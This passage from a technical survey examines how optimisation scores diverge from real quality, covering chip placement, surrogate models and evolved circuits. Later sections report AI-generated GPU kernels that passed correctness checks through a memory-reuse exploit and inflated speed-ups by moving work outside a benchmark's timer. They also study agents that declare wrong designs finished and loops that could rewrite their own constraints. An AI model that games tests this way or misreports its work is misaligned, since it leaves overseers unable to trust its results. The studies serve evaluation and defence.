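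Ma and Zhao found that searching more candidates made some surrogates safer, among those that predict by averaging results from similar designs. A likely reason is that an average of past results cannot exceed the best of them, so these surrogates mostly overstate mediocre designs, which never rank first. A surrogate that extends a trend beyond its data can predict a score higher than any past result.

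### Conservative models and what caution costs

One remedy is to train the surrogate to give low scores to the designs that a search would otherwise exploit. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this by running the search during training. They start from a known design and change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the surrogate's score. They then adjust the surrogate $\hat f$ to minimise

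$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat f(x)]\right)$$

The first term rewards accuracy on the known results $y$. The second lowers the scores of the designs that the search reached and raises those of the known designs. $\alpha$ sets the strength of this second effect. If it is too small, the surrogate still scores unfamiliar designs too high, and if it is too large, the search never moves beyond the known designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training lowered the surrogate's scores.

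Trabucco and colleagues compared this method with the same kind of step-by-step search using an ordinary surrogate. Each method proposed 128 designs per task, and the benchmark then scored them. The table gives the median score for four tasks, averaged over eight trials (higher is better).

| Task | Best design in the data | Cautious surrogate | Ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged "Ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.134 |
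| Body of a "D'Kitty" robot | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.509 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.092 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.476 |

Caution greatly improved the robot designs, but the median cautious design matched the best known design for only one robot and fell short for the other two. The best of the 128 designs beat the known designs on every task, but finding it requires testing each one for real. The ordinary surrogate could give good designs when the number of steps was well chosen, but more steps soon made them worse, as in the example of the part.

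On the superconductors, the ordinary surrogate's median design scored above the best known material, while the cautious surrogate's scored slightly below it. This is consistent with good designs lying outside the data, in a region where the ordinary surrogate's trend happens to hold. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the benchmark scores superconductors with a random forest, another learned model, rather than with laboratory measurements.

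The example of the part shows the same trade-off. A search that never leaves the tested range stops at $x = 1$ with a quality of 3, missing the best design at $x = 2$ with a quality of 4. If the measurement noise is much larger than 0.17, testing a few designs between 0 and 1 cannot show whether quality peaks at $x = 2$ or keeps rising. The right amount of caution depends on how designs perform where there is no data. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the central difficulty of the field is that the data may barely cover the region with the best designs.

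A simpler remedy is to limit how far the search can move from the training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures a wing's distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data and rejects any wing beyond a fixed threshold. It then uses 60 separate simulation runs to check whether the limit was strict enough. When the surrogate is a deep neural network, its estimates of its own uncertainty become less reliable on unfamiliar data, so they are a riskier basis for the limit.

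Other methods skip scoring and searching, and instead train a model to generate designs for a requested score. They still have to extrapolate if the requested score is higher than any in the data. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) notes that many of the cautious methods define "unfamiliar" by the behaviour of one particular surrogate or search, so they may miss other places where the surrogate is wrong.

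The more elaborate methods don't always perform better, either. *Design-Bench* (2022), which supplies the tasks in the table, found that simple searches did comparatively well and concluded that the field needs more careful tuning. But without new tests, engineers have no reliable way to tune the number of steps or the degree of caution, and *Design-Bench* leaves that problem to future work.

### Costs missing from the score

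A score can also be accurate for everything it measures and still omit something that matters. Architecture 2.0 gives the example of an accelerator that runs its own part of a program very fast but barely speeds up the whole program. Let $f$ be the share of the original running time that the accelerator can take over and $s$ its speed-up on that share. Let the two $\epsilon$ terms be the time spent on moving data across the interface and on extra software, as shares of the original running time. The speed-up of the whole program is at most

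$$S \le \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s + \epsilon_{\text{interface}} + \epsilon_{\text{software}}}$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 20. Without overheads, the program needs 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43 of its original time, a speed-up of 2.33. If each of the two overheads takes 0.1 of the original time, the program needs 0.63, and the speed-up falls to 1.59. Even an infinitely fast accelerator would then give a speed-up of only 1.67. If the overheads add up to more than 0.57, the program runs slower than it would without the accelerator.

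A loop that scores designs by $s$ alone cannot detect any of this, and further search can make the result worse. If the loop finds a larger accelerator with an $s$ of 40, but feeding it data raises the interface overhead from 0.1 to 0.15, the score doubles while the speed-up of the whole program falls from 1.59 to 1.50. This happens whenever the remaining ways to raise the score add more unscored overhead than they save. Wire length in chip placement and running time in generated GPU code can also omit such overhead when used as scores.

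The overhead also depends on how the program divides its work. Suppose each call to an accelerator with an $s$ of 20 takes 10 microseconds to set up. A task that takes 100 microseconds on the main processor then takes 15 on the accelerator, which is 6.7 times faster. A task that takes 5 microseconds on the main processor takes 10.25 on the accelerator, about twice as long. Architecture 2.0 therefore recommends rejecting an accelerator until someone has measured the whole program with compiler-generated code. Otherwise, the reported speed may be one that only hand-written code can reach.

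### Matching the remedy to the cause

When a surrogate's favourite design disappoints, engineers can split the gap into two parts. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the surrogate's score for design $x$, $f(x)$ the evaluator's result and $u(x)$ the design's true value in use, all in the same units:

$$\hat f(x) - u(x) = \big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - u(x)\big]$$

Running the evaluator on the design reveals the first bracket, but further runs won't reveal the second because they all omit the same cost.

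| Cause | More measurements | Staying near known designs | Changing the objective | More search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in the scores | help if the errors are fresh | does not remove the error | not needed | usually improves the pick, but overstates it more |
| Surrogate wrong on unfamiliar designs | help if they cover the new region | helps, but can exclude better designs | not needed | can make the pick worse |
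| Cost missing from the score | do not help if they omit the same cost | can limit the damage | needed | can make the pick worse |

New measurements are especially useful when a surrogate is wrong, but they do not immediately make it good at choosing settings. Ma and Zhao trained a surrogate on only the worse half of the settings for a prediction program, so it had to extrapolate to find good ones. When they accepted its choice without a test, the predicted result was 0.43 but the actual result was 0.34. Recommending only settings they had tested eliminated such overestimates. Even so, this surrogate's suggestions led to worse recommendations than random search for most of the 340-test budget.

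Staying near known designs can limit the size of a cost missing from the score, because a small change to a working design usually adds only a small cost. The loop will still select the nearby design that saves most on the costs it measures. Engineers can fix the ranking only by adding the missing cost to the score or using a test that includes it. The new score is still a proxy, and it cannot include a cost that nobody has thought of.

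### When the right order is enough

A surrogate does not have to be accurate to pick good designs. A score equal to twice the true quality plus 100 predicts quality badly but always picks the best candidate. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate's pick is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every possible group of candidates if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If it reverses such a pair, it will pick the worse one from a group containing only those two. Conversely, if it picks a design more than $\varepsilon$ below the best in a group, it must have reversed the order of that design and the best one.

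A surrogate's ranking of designs can be good enough for a shortlist even if it only partly agrees with the true ranking. Ma and Zhao used surrogates trained on one image-recognition task to choose neural-network designs for two others. The surrogates' rankings correlated only 0.61 to 0.69 with the true rankings on the new tasks, but the chosen designs did better than about 87% of all the designs.

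The condition also shows when a missing cost is harmless. If every accelerator has the same $f$ and the same overheads, the one with the highest $s$ also gives the highest speed-up for the whole program. The score $s$ is then good for choosing among them, but it is bad for comparing accelerators with different interfaces or for deciding whether to build one at all.

Similarly, the straight-line surrogate for the part ranks every design between 0 and 2 correctly, even though it overstates the best one's score by more than half. Beyond 2, it puts every pair of designs in the wrong order. A ranking that holds for the designs already tested may therefore fail on the ones a search proposes next. Even a perfect ranking cannot show whether the top design meets a fixed limit, such as the 8 milliseconds allowed for each video frame in the processor example. To check that, engineers need an accurate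 value for the design they intend to use.

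## How far have scores and real quality come apart in practice?

One of the best-measured gaps between a score and real quality comes from chip placement, which means deciding where each component sits on the silicon. The largest components, mostly blocks of memory, are called macros. In 2021, Google researchers described in *Nature* a reinforcement-learning agent, now known as AlphaChip, that places macros one at a time. Completing a layout after every attempt would take too long, so the agent learns from a quick score instead.

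### AlphaChip's score and the finished chip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed that score, parts of which Google had not released as readable code. It is a cost, so lower is better:

$$R = W + \gamma D + \lambda C$$

To calculate the wirelength term $W$, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of pins that a wire must connect. It then averages the rectangles' width plus height and divides by the width plus height of the layout. $D$ is the average density of the most crowded 10% of grid squares, and $C$ is the average of the highest 5% of wiring congestion estimates.

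The choice of weights can change a search that mainly relieves congestion into one that mainly shortens wires. The *Nature* paper gives both weights as 0.01, Google's released code sets $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.5, and Google engineers advised Cheng and colleagues to use 0.5 for both. In 18 training runs on Ariane, a small open-source processor, $W$, $D$ and $C$ averaged 0.106, 0.528 and 1.047. With these averages, wirelength makes up 12% of the total when both weights are 0.5 and 87% when both are 0.01.

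Engineers want a fast, small chip that uses little power. They can measure these qualities only after software has placed the logic cells, routed the wires and repaired what it can. They measure timing as slack, the time a signal has to spare before its deadline. Slack is negative when the signal arrives late. The worst slack is that of the latest signal, and the total negative slack is the sum for all late signals.

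Cheng and colleagues took 15 AlphaChip placements of Ariane, all with scores below 0.9, and ran each through commercial layout software. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of placements:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For power, $\tau$ was 0.048, which means that among the 105 pairs formed by the 15 placements, the placement with the better score used less power in about 55 and more in about 50, only slightly better than chance. The group repeated the test with 30 placements in a 7-nanometre academic process, in a follow-up that a journal accepted in December 2025.

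| Final measure | Correlation with the score, 15 placements (45 nm) | Correlation with the score, 30 placements (7 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 |
| Worst slack | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 |

If the score and the final measure were unrelated, 95% of coefficients would fall within about ±0.38 for samples of 15 and ±0.25 for samples of 30. So the 2023 test was too small to establish any of these correlations or to rule out moderate ones. The larger test shows a link with wirelength and power, but no clear one with timing.

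Both samples contain only placements that already scored well, and restricting the range of scores weakens almost any correlation. A fair test of the score as a whole would include bad placements too. But most of a search consists of comparing good placements, and the final design comes from among them.

A comparison across different placement methods covers a wider range of scores. These are the 2023 results for BlackParrot, a larger processor, in the 45-nanometre process:

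| Method | Score | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Worst slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.921 | 30.9 | 4,524 | −156 | −1,840 |
| AutoDMP (Nvidia) | 1.007 | 23.4 | 4,439 | −190 | −1,183 |
| AlphaChip | 1.021 | 36.8 | 4,627 | −185 | −1,041 |
| Commercial placer (Cadence) | 1.022 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356 |
| Human experts | 1.275 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −322 |
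| RePlAce (academic) | 1.346 | 33.0 | 4,592 | −252 | −6,723 |

Among the placers in the table other than RePlAce, those with better scores had worse total slack. AlphaChip and the commercial placer had nearly the same score, but AlphaChip's layout needed 59% more wire. Better scores didn't go with worse slack on every design. On Ariane in the same process, AlphaChip had the second-best score and the best total slack.

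Some of the mismatch is noise. Cheng and colleagues ran simulated annealing six times on Ariane with different random seeds. This search method makes random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones. The scores all fell between 0.751 and 0.755, while total negative slack ranged from −56 to −230 nanoseconds. Part of that spread probably comes from the later layout software, and no placement score could predict that part.

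The formula's main fault, though, is that it has no term for timing. A chip can run no faster than its slowest path allows. If a new placement shortens 999 of 1,000 equal wires by 10% and lengthens the last one, which is on the slowest path, by 50%, the total wirelength falls by 9.9% but the chip gets slower.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, found the same problem with a simpler score, the estimated length of the wires between macros (macro wirelength). Their benchmark, ChiPBench, takes each method's placement through a complete open-source layout process. It has 20 circuits, but only eight contain macros. Compared with the layout software's own placer, WireMask-EA cut macro wirelength by 35%, but the finished layouts had 10% more wire and their worst timing slack was 8.5% worse. Of the six methods tested, MaskPlace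 had by far the worst macro wirelength, 68% above that of the software's own placer, but the best timing slack, both worst-case and total.

A more accurate wirelength estimate would not solve this. Wang and colleagues found that an estimate covering all components, not only macros, tracked the final wirelength very closely, but that final wirelength correlated only weakly with timing. On one version of Ariane, AutoDMP produced the shortest wires and the worst timing. The layout software had inserted fewer buffers, which are small amplifiers that speed up a signal on a long wire, so the chip used less area and power but its signals arrived late.

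There is still a case for rough feedback. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested three shortcuts in AlphaChip's scoring: grouping the small cells, ignoring exact pin positions and snapping macros to a grid. They saved a lot of time without making the feedback much worse. This is good evidence for using shortcuts to compute the score, but it doesn't establish that the score predicts timing.

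In all of this work, people found the mismatch by running the whole layout process. The learned model overrated WingBench's swept wings because the search went outside its data, but that explanation doesn't apply here because AlphaChip's score is a fixed formula.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers have argued for years about whether AlphaChip's placements are good, which is a separate question from whether its score is good. The *Nature* paper claimed that the method matched or beat human engineers on all key measures in under six hours. In the 2023 tests, human experts beat it on the larger designs. Simulated annealing reached a better score in four of six cases, although AlphaChip had better total slack in four of six. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) concluded that the method lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and that errors undermined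 the integrity of the *Nature* paper.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for the Google side, objecting mainly that Cheng and colleagues did not run the published method. The 2023 tests skipped pre-training, in which the agent practises on other chips first. They used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and they stopped training early. They also used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, whereas Google designs for 7 nanometres and below. This last objection has some merit in general. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), another chapter of Architecture 2.0, warns that an improvement measured on an open 45-nanometre library does not automatically carry over to a modern process.

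Goldie and colleagues also cite AlphaChip's use in production. They count 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three generations of Google's TPU, its machine-learning chip, and seven in its Axion processors. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1 with 4 ties. *Nature* investigated the complaints, found in the authors' favour and published an addendum in September 2024.

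Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the *Nature* work, report that Markov co-authored one of the two critical studies he reviewed and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Outsiders can't use Google's own figures to settle the dispute, because software licences forbid publishing the comparison with commercial tools. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance, but the companies did not supply them.

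In their follow-up, Cheng and colleagues answer most of the technical objections. They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, doubled the training length, added 7-nanometre designs and raised the number of collecting processes to 256. That is still half the computing power of the *Nature* set-up, although they found little gain in speed beyond 256 processes. In 2023 they had criticised AlphaChip for benefiting from placement information already present in its input, but they found no such advantage in the new tests.

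Pre-training helped on some designs. On BlackParrot at 7 nanometres, it cut routed wirelength by 22% compared with training from scratch. But the pre-trained agent's timing was still worse than that of simulated annealing or human experts. Its total negative slack was −1,449 nanoseconds, compared with −425 for simulated annealing and −357 for human experts. The agent ran for 58 hours on 8 graphics processors and 576 processor threads, while simulated annealing took under 10 hours on 80 threads and no graphics processors. On BlackParrot at 12 nanometres, the pre-trained agent had slightly better timing than simulated annealing. Overall, Cheng and colleagues still put simulated annealing and human experts ahead, and as of November 2025 they knew of no published work by others that had successfully reproduced the *Nature* claims.

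The public evidence favors the critics' view that AlphaChip does not beat strong conventional methods. That could be true even though Google's engineers found its layouts good enough to use on their own chips. Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts even after AlphaChip was outperforming human experts on the metrics, which suggests that the engineers did not judge the layouts by those metrics alone.

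Newer placement research largely assumes that the score is a weak measure of quality. *DiversePlace* (2026) trains an agent to produce several good but different layouts, so that engineers can choose among them using later measurements. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists power delivery, routability and the empty margins around macros as further influences on quality, and favours learning a reward from human experts' layouts. Such a reward could capture aspects of quality that nobody has written down, but it would still be a surrogate and so would be less reliable on unfamiliar layouts.

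### Generated GPU code

A chip placement with a good score does have short estimated wires or low congestion, but some of the gains reported for Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer did not exist.

Sakana, a company in Tokyo, announced the system in February 2025. Language models wrote kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, and an evolutionary search kept the fastest ones that passed a correctness check. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on common operations. Outside programmers ran the published code within days and found that one kernel with a very large claimed speed-up was about three times slower than PyTorch.

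They traced the problem to memory reuse. To check a kernel, an evaluator can run a trusted program and the new kernel on the same input, then compare the outputs. If the graphics processor gives the new kernel the same stretch of memory that just held the trusted answer, a kernel that computes nothing can pass by leaving that answer in place, and it will be extremely fast. Sakana confirmed that the search had found a memory exploit that bypassed the correctness check in some cases, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its results.

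The fault was a loophole in the evaluator. A search only has to hit such a loophole once for the false result to score highest, as with rare, enormous errors in a noisy test.

Systems can also raise their scores by exploiting how a benchmark measures time. In July 2025 the company DeepReinforce described CUDA-L1, a reinforcement-learning system trained on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems. The benchmark timed only the main queue of work on the graphics processor. In 82 of the 250 tasks, the early kernels moved their work to another queue, so the timing stopped before the work was done. The first version of the paper reported an average speed-up of 17.7×. A later version reported an average of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×, which means that half the tasks gained 42% or less and a few very large gains pulled up the average.

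Some KernelBench tasks were defective because their correct output was always close to zero or constant, so a kernel could pass without doing the calculation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, removed these tasks, and its best agent then averaged a speed-up of about 1.8 on the remaining tasks. Sakana researchers later released robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel under more varied conditions, so a shortcut that works for one input is more likely to fail.

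The studies used different agents and task sets, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for how many claimed speed-ups were real. They do suggest that real gains on these tasks were often well below a factor of two, and that claims of a tenfold or greater speed-up needed checking. Simple arithmetic can expose the worst claims. A kernel that has to read and write 2 gigabytes on a processor that can move 2,000 gigabytes per second needs at least a millisecond. If its reported time is a tenth of that, either the kernel skipped some of the work or the timer failed to measure all of it.

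### Evolved circuits

Engineers saw such surprises long before language models, even when they tested on real hardware. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The search configured a 10-by-10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rewrite. The circuit had no clock to measure time. Thompson scored every candidate on the physical chip, and after a few thousand generations the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

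When Thompson disabled the circuit's cells one at a time, he found several that affected the result even though no wired path led from them to the output. They presumably acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with neighbouring cells, effects that digital designers normally work hard to exclude. The circuit also performed worse when he loaded the same design into a different part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over roughly the range of temperatures it had been exposed to during the search.

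The score was accurate, since the circuit did tell the tones apart, but it omitted the requirement that the design work on other chips and in other conditions. Moving the circuit and changing the temperature exposed the omission. A simulator would have ruled out both the strange physics and the unusually compact circuit that depended on it.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported an odder result in 2002. They were evolving an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, out of transistors on a reconfigurable board. Some high-scoring circuits generated no wave of their own. They acted as radio receivers, using the board's tracks as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computer equipment.

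This was a loophole in the evaluator, like the reused memory. The test checked only whether a suitable wave came out, so a circuit could pass without producing the wave itself. Bird and Layzell discovered this by investigating how the circuits worked, which a loop that keeps only the score would not do. Repeating the test in the same laboratory would have given the same wrong result every time, because the computers were still on.

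### Letting agents revise the objective

In each of these cases a person noticed the problem and could then change the score or the test. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, propose to automate some of that work. Their system, SAGA, has two nested loops. The inner loop searches for designs that do well on the current objectives, using any standard method. The outer loop consists of language-model agents that change the objectives in four steps:

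1. A planner proposes objectives based on the task and the progress so far.
2. An implementer turns them into scoring programs.
3. An optimiser runs the inner loop.
4. An analyser examines the resulting designs and reports what is wrong with them, and the planner starts again.

Scientists can take part in both the planning and the analysis, comment on the analysis only, or leave everything to the agents.

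Du and colleagues first used SAGA to look for antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. It started with objectives for high activity and low toxicity, and had to avoid known antibiotic structures. When they ran the inner loop alone with these objectives fixed, it pushed predicted activity too far and produced molecules that looked much less like usable drugs. This is another example of the omitted-cost problem, possibly compounded by errors in the activity model.

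When the outer loop ran on its own, the analyser identified a trade-off between activity and drug-likeness, and found that the top molecules contained too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and the next molecules were better balanced.

The laboratory results are encouraging but early. Du and colleagues made SAGA's top 28 molecules, and four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a second compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four had little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. That molecule is very unlike any known antibiotic, but its effective dose was high (128 micrograms per millilitre), and Du and colleagues say its potency and ability to enter bacteria still need work.

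In a second project, SAGA designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to attach to PD-L1, a protein that cancer drugs target. Three bound to it, with dissociation constants of 300 to 400 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding, and antibody drugs often reach about 1 or less). SAGA's combined score separated binders from non-binders with a p-value of 0.03, and no standard score did so on its own. With only three binders, that result could easily change in a larger test.

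These experiments confirm that SAGA can produce molecules that work to some degree. They are weaker evidence that revising the objectives was the reason, since the antibiotic experiment tested SAGA's molecules but not those from the fixed-objective search. The comparison between the two searches relies on computed scores. One measure on which SAGA did better was drug-likeness, which its revised objectives targeted, and a system usually improves on a measure after it starts optimising something close to it.

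A loop that writes its own objectives can write bad ones. If it cannot find a processor that finishes a frame in 8 milliseconds, adding a term for memory traffic may help it search, but raising the limit to 10 milliseconds only hides the failure. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* therefore requires an independent check whenever a system may change the tests or constraints used to judge it. The evaluator must own this check, and the system must not be able to alter or bypass it.

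SAGA had outside checks of this kind. Scientists supplied the measures for the final computer evaluation, an expert later confirmed that the metabolic-stability score was sound, and laboratory tests on bacteria provided a check that didn't depend on any of the scores. SAGA's revised objectives had ranked all 28 tested molecules at the top, but 24 of them fell short of 80% inhibition in the laboratory, even with the helper compound.

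## How often do agents declare a wrong design finished?

A language-model agent decides when to stop, and it usually declares the design finished when it does. Researchers need an independent check to count how many of these designs are silent failures. Mechanical parts suit such a check well because software can measure a digital solid exactly.

### An experiment with exact measurements

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested agents on 13 written specifications for simple parts, such as a washer, a stepped shaft and a plate with recessed bolt holes. For each one, the agent wrote Python code to build the part. The test software ran the code and measured the resulting solid against the specification. The 122 checks across the 13 tasks covered overall dimensions, volume, hole depth and the position of each bolt hole. A part passed only if it met every check for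 its task within a set tolerance.

Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7 Max) tried each task three times, which gives 156 attempts in each of three conditions:

- **Single attempt:** the agent writes the code once and never sees the result.
- **Measure, then claim:** the agent receives the measurements of each version and can revise it. The software accepts a claim of completion only after the agent has seen the measurements of its final code.
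- **Planner, coder and checker:** one model plays all three roles, and the checker reads the measurements and decides whether the part is finished.

The measurements never included the targets or a verdict, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification itself.

Rodrigues and colleagues define two main quantities:

$$\text{silent-failure rate} = \Pr(\text{valid solid, claimed complete, and wrong})$$

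$$\text{claim precision} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{claimed complete})$$

The silent-failure rate excludes code that produces no valid solid, which a user would notice, and wrong parts that the agent doesn't claim are finished.

| | Single attempt | Measure, then claim | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts, of 156 | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Claims of completion | 153 | 126 | 89 |
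| Correct claims | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Claim precision | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Silent failures | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Silent-failure rate | 14.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

In single attempts, agents wrongly declared a design finished 55 times. In 33 of those cases, the code had produced no valid part, which anyone who ran it would discover. The other 22 were silent failures, where the code produced a valid part but the design was wrong.

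When agents had to see the measurements first, they made 21 more correct parts, and 30 of the 35 attempts that still failed ended without a claim of completion. The other five were silent failures, in which the agent claimed that a wrong part was finished. One was a flanged bushing from DeepSeek with a bore 15 millimetres long instead of the required 30. The agent noted this shortfall in its final message but still claimed completion with a confidence of 0.60.

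The checker was about as precise, but it approved fewer parts and held back 11 that were correct. Another 53 attempts in that condition never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues also recorded each role's account of the part's intended or actual dimensions. These accounts differed more in attempts that never produced a solid than in attempts with correct parts, but they differed no more in the seven attempts with a valid but wrong part. Agreement between the roles was therefore little help in finding plausible mistakes.

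### The rule about claims

The second condition adds measurements to the single attempt, along with a rule that the agent must see them before it can claim completion. To separate their effects, Rodrigues and colleagues reran the loop with identical feedback but an older rule that let an agent send new code and claim completion at the same time. If an agent did so, the attempt ended before the agent had seen the new code's measurements.

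Under the older rule, 14 of 156 attempts failed silently, compared with 5 under the stricter rule. Claim precision was 67.6% under the older rule and 96.0% under the stricter one. Agents working under the older rule made 100 correct parts, the same number as in single attempts. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the stricter rule about claims rather than to the feedback.

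The evidence on silent failures alone is borderline, because a gap at least this large would appear about 5.6% of the time if the rule made no difference. Qwen had no silent failures under the older rule and two under the stricter one. For two of the four models, the older-rule runs also took place three months after the stricter-rule runs, and one of these models ran through a different service.

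The difference in claim precision is far too large to be due to chance, but much of it probably comes from code that built nothing. If agents claimed all 100 of their correct parts under the older rule, a precision of 67.6% would mean 148 claims. Of the 48 wrong claims, only 14 would be silent failures.

The stricter rule works by making agents read the measurements, so the comparison doesn't show that measurements are useless. In practice, a loop should not let an agent finish until the agent has seen the test results for its final design. The drawback is that agents read more, about 2,800 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt in the measure-then-claim condition, compared with about 200 in single attempts.

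### Stated confidence

Agents also gave a probability that the part met every requirement. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the parts with a stated confidence of 0.8 are correct. Rodrigues and colleagues measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sorted the attempts into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

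$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{mean confidence}_b - \text{share correct}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of attempts in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of attempts. In single attempts, average confidence was 0.97 but only 64% of parts were correct, and the error was 0.32. The error fell to 0.09 when agents had to see measurements before claiming completion, and to 0.11 with the checker.

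An agent's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not distinguish correct parts from wrong ones. In the measure-then-claim condition, Qwen gave a confidence of 1.0 whether its part was right or wrong, and its calibration error was only 0.05 because 95% of its parts were correct.

The AUC measures how often correct parts received higher confidence than wrong ones (0.5 is chance). With the stricter rule, it rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Haiku and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek, but fell from 0.65 to 0.50 for Qwen. Sonnet made no wrong parts under that rule, so it has no AUC.

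Across all three conditions, silent failures had an average confidence of 0.93. An engineer who inspected only low-confidence parts would therefore have missed most of them.

### Auditing the grader

All of these figures depend on the grading script, and its first version was too lenient. It didn't check hole depth, for example, so it passed an 8-millimetre plate whose four holes stopped at 5 millimetres.

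Rodrigues and colleagues tightened the checks and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The stricter checks found 17 silent failures that the first version had missed, more than a third of the 48 among these attempts. The 519 attempts include earlier runs and a fifth model, so they differ from the 468 in the table. There could be more silent failures involving requirements that the script still doesn't check.

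The script can also reject good parts. To look for such errors, a mechanical engineer scored 81 parts, including all 31 silent failures in the table, without seeing the script's results. The engineer is a co-author of the paper but wrote neither the specifications nor the script. The engineer's results matched the script's on 67 parts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64, below the team's target of 0.8.

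Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned one L-shaped bracket. Its specification gave a base of 60 by 40 millimetres and a wall 8 millimetres thick, but did not make clear whether the 40 millimetres included the wall, and the agents had no way to ask. The script checked for a total depth of 40 millimetres, while the engineer expected 48. By the engineer's reading, 9 of the 13 brackets that the script had counted as silent failures were correct.

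| Silent-failure rate | Single attempt | Measure, then claim |
|---|---|---|
| As graded | 22 of 156 (14.1%) | 5 of 156 (3.2%) |
| Accepting three parts the engineer passed in other tasks | 20 of 156 (12.8%) | 4 of 156 (2.6%) |
| Leaving out the bracket task | 16 of 144 (11.1%) | 2 of 144 (1.4%) |

The difference between the conditions remains after each correction and doesn't depend on strict tolerances. Even with every tolerance four times as wide, 15 single attempts were silent failures, compared with 5 under the stricter rule. Most of the faults were large, such as a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place.

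The absolute rates are much less certain. The 95% interval for the 14.1% rate, which allows for the small number of tasks, runs from 5.8% to 24.4%. Two tasks, the bracket and a plate with recessed holes, account for 19 of the 31 silent failures, so a different selection of parts could easily change the total. All the designs are single parts of common types, and none has to fit into an assembly. A part that passes may still be impossible to manufacture.

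The choice of model matters too. In single attempts, 7 of the 19 valid parts that DeepSeek declared finished were wrong, compared with 4 of 39 for Sonnet. Most of the runs date from June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Professional engineering software

Newer models also make false claims when the work is harder. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. Some tasks involve drawing one part, while others require carrying a design through several programs. Scripts check the geometry, simulation results and electrical connections in the delivered files. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100.

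Gao and colleagues analysed 1,506 runs that scored zero:

| How the failed run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declared the task complete | 712 | 47% |
| The agent ran out of turns | 706 | 47% |
| The agent declared failure | 48 | 3% |
| The run exceeded its time limit | 37 | 2% |
| The desktop closed or restarted | 3 | under 1% |

In 94% of the failures, the agent either declared the design finished prematurely or ran out of turns. Agents rarely reported that they had failed. In one case, an agent declared a design finished after cutting a channel into the wrong face of a lid for a microfluidic device, which moves tiny amounts of liquid.

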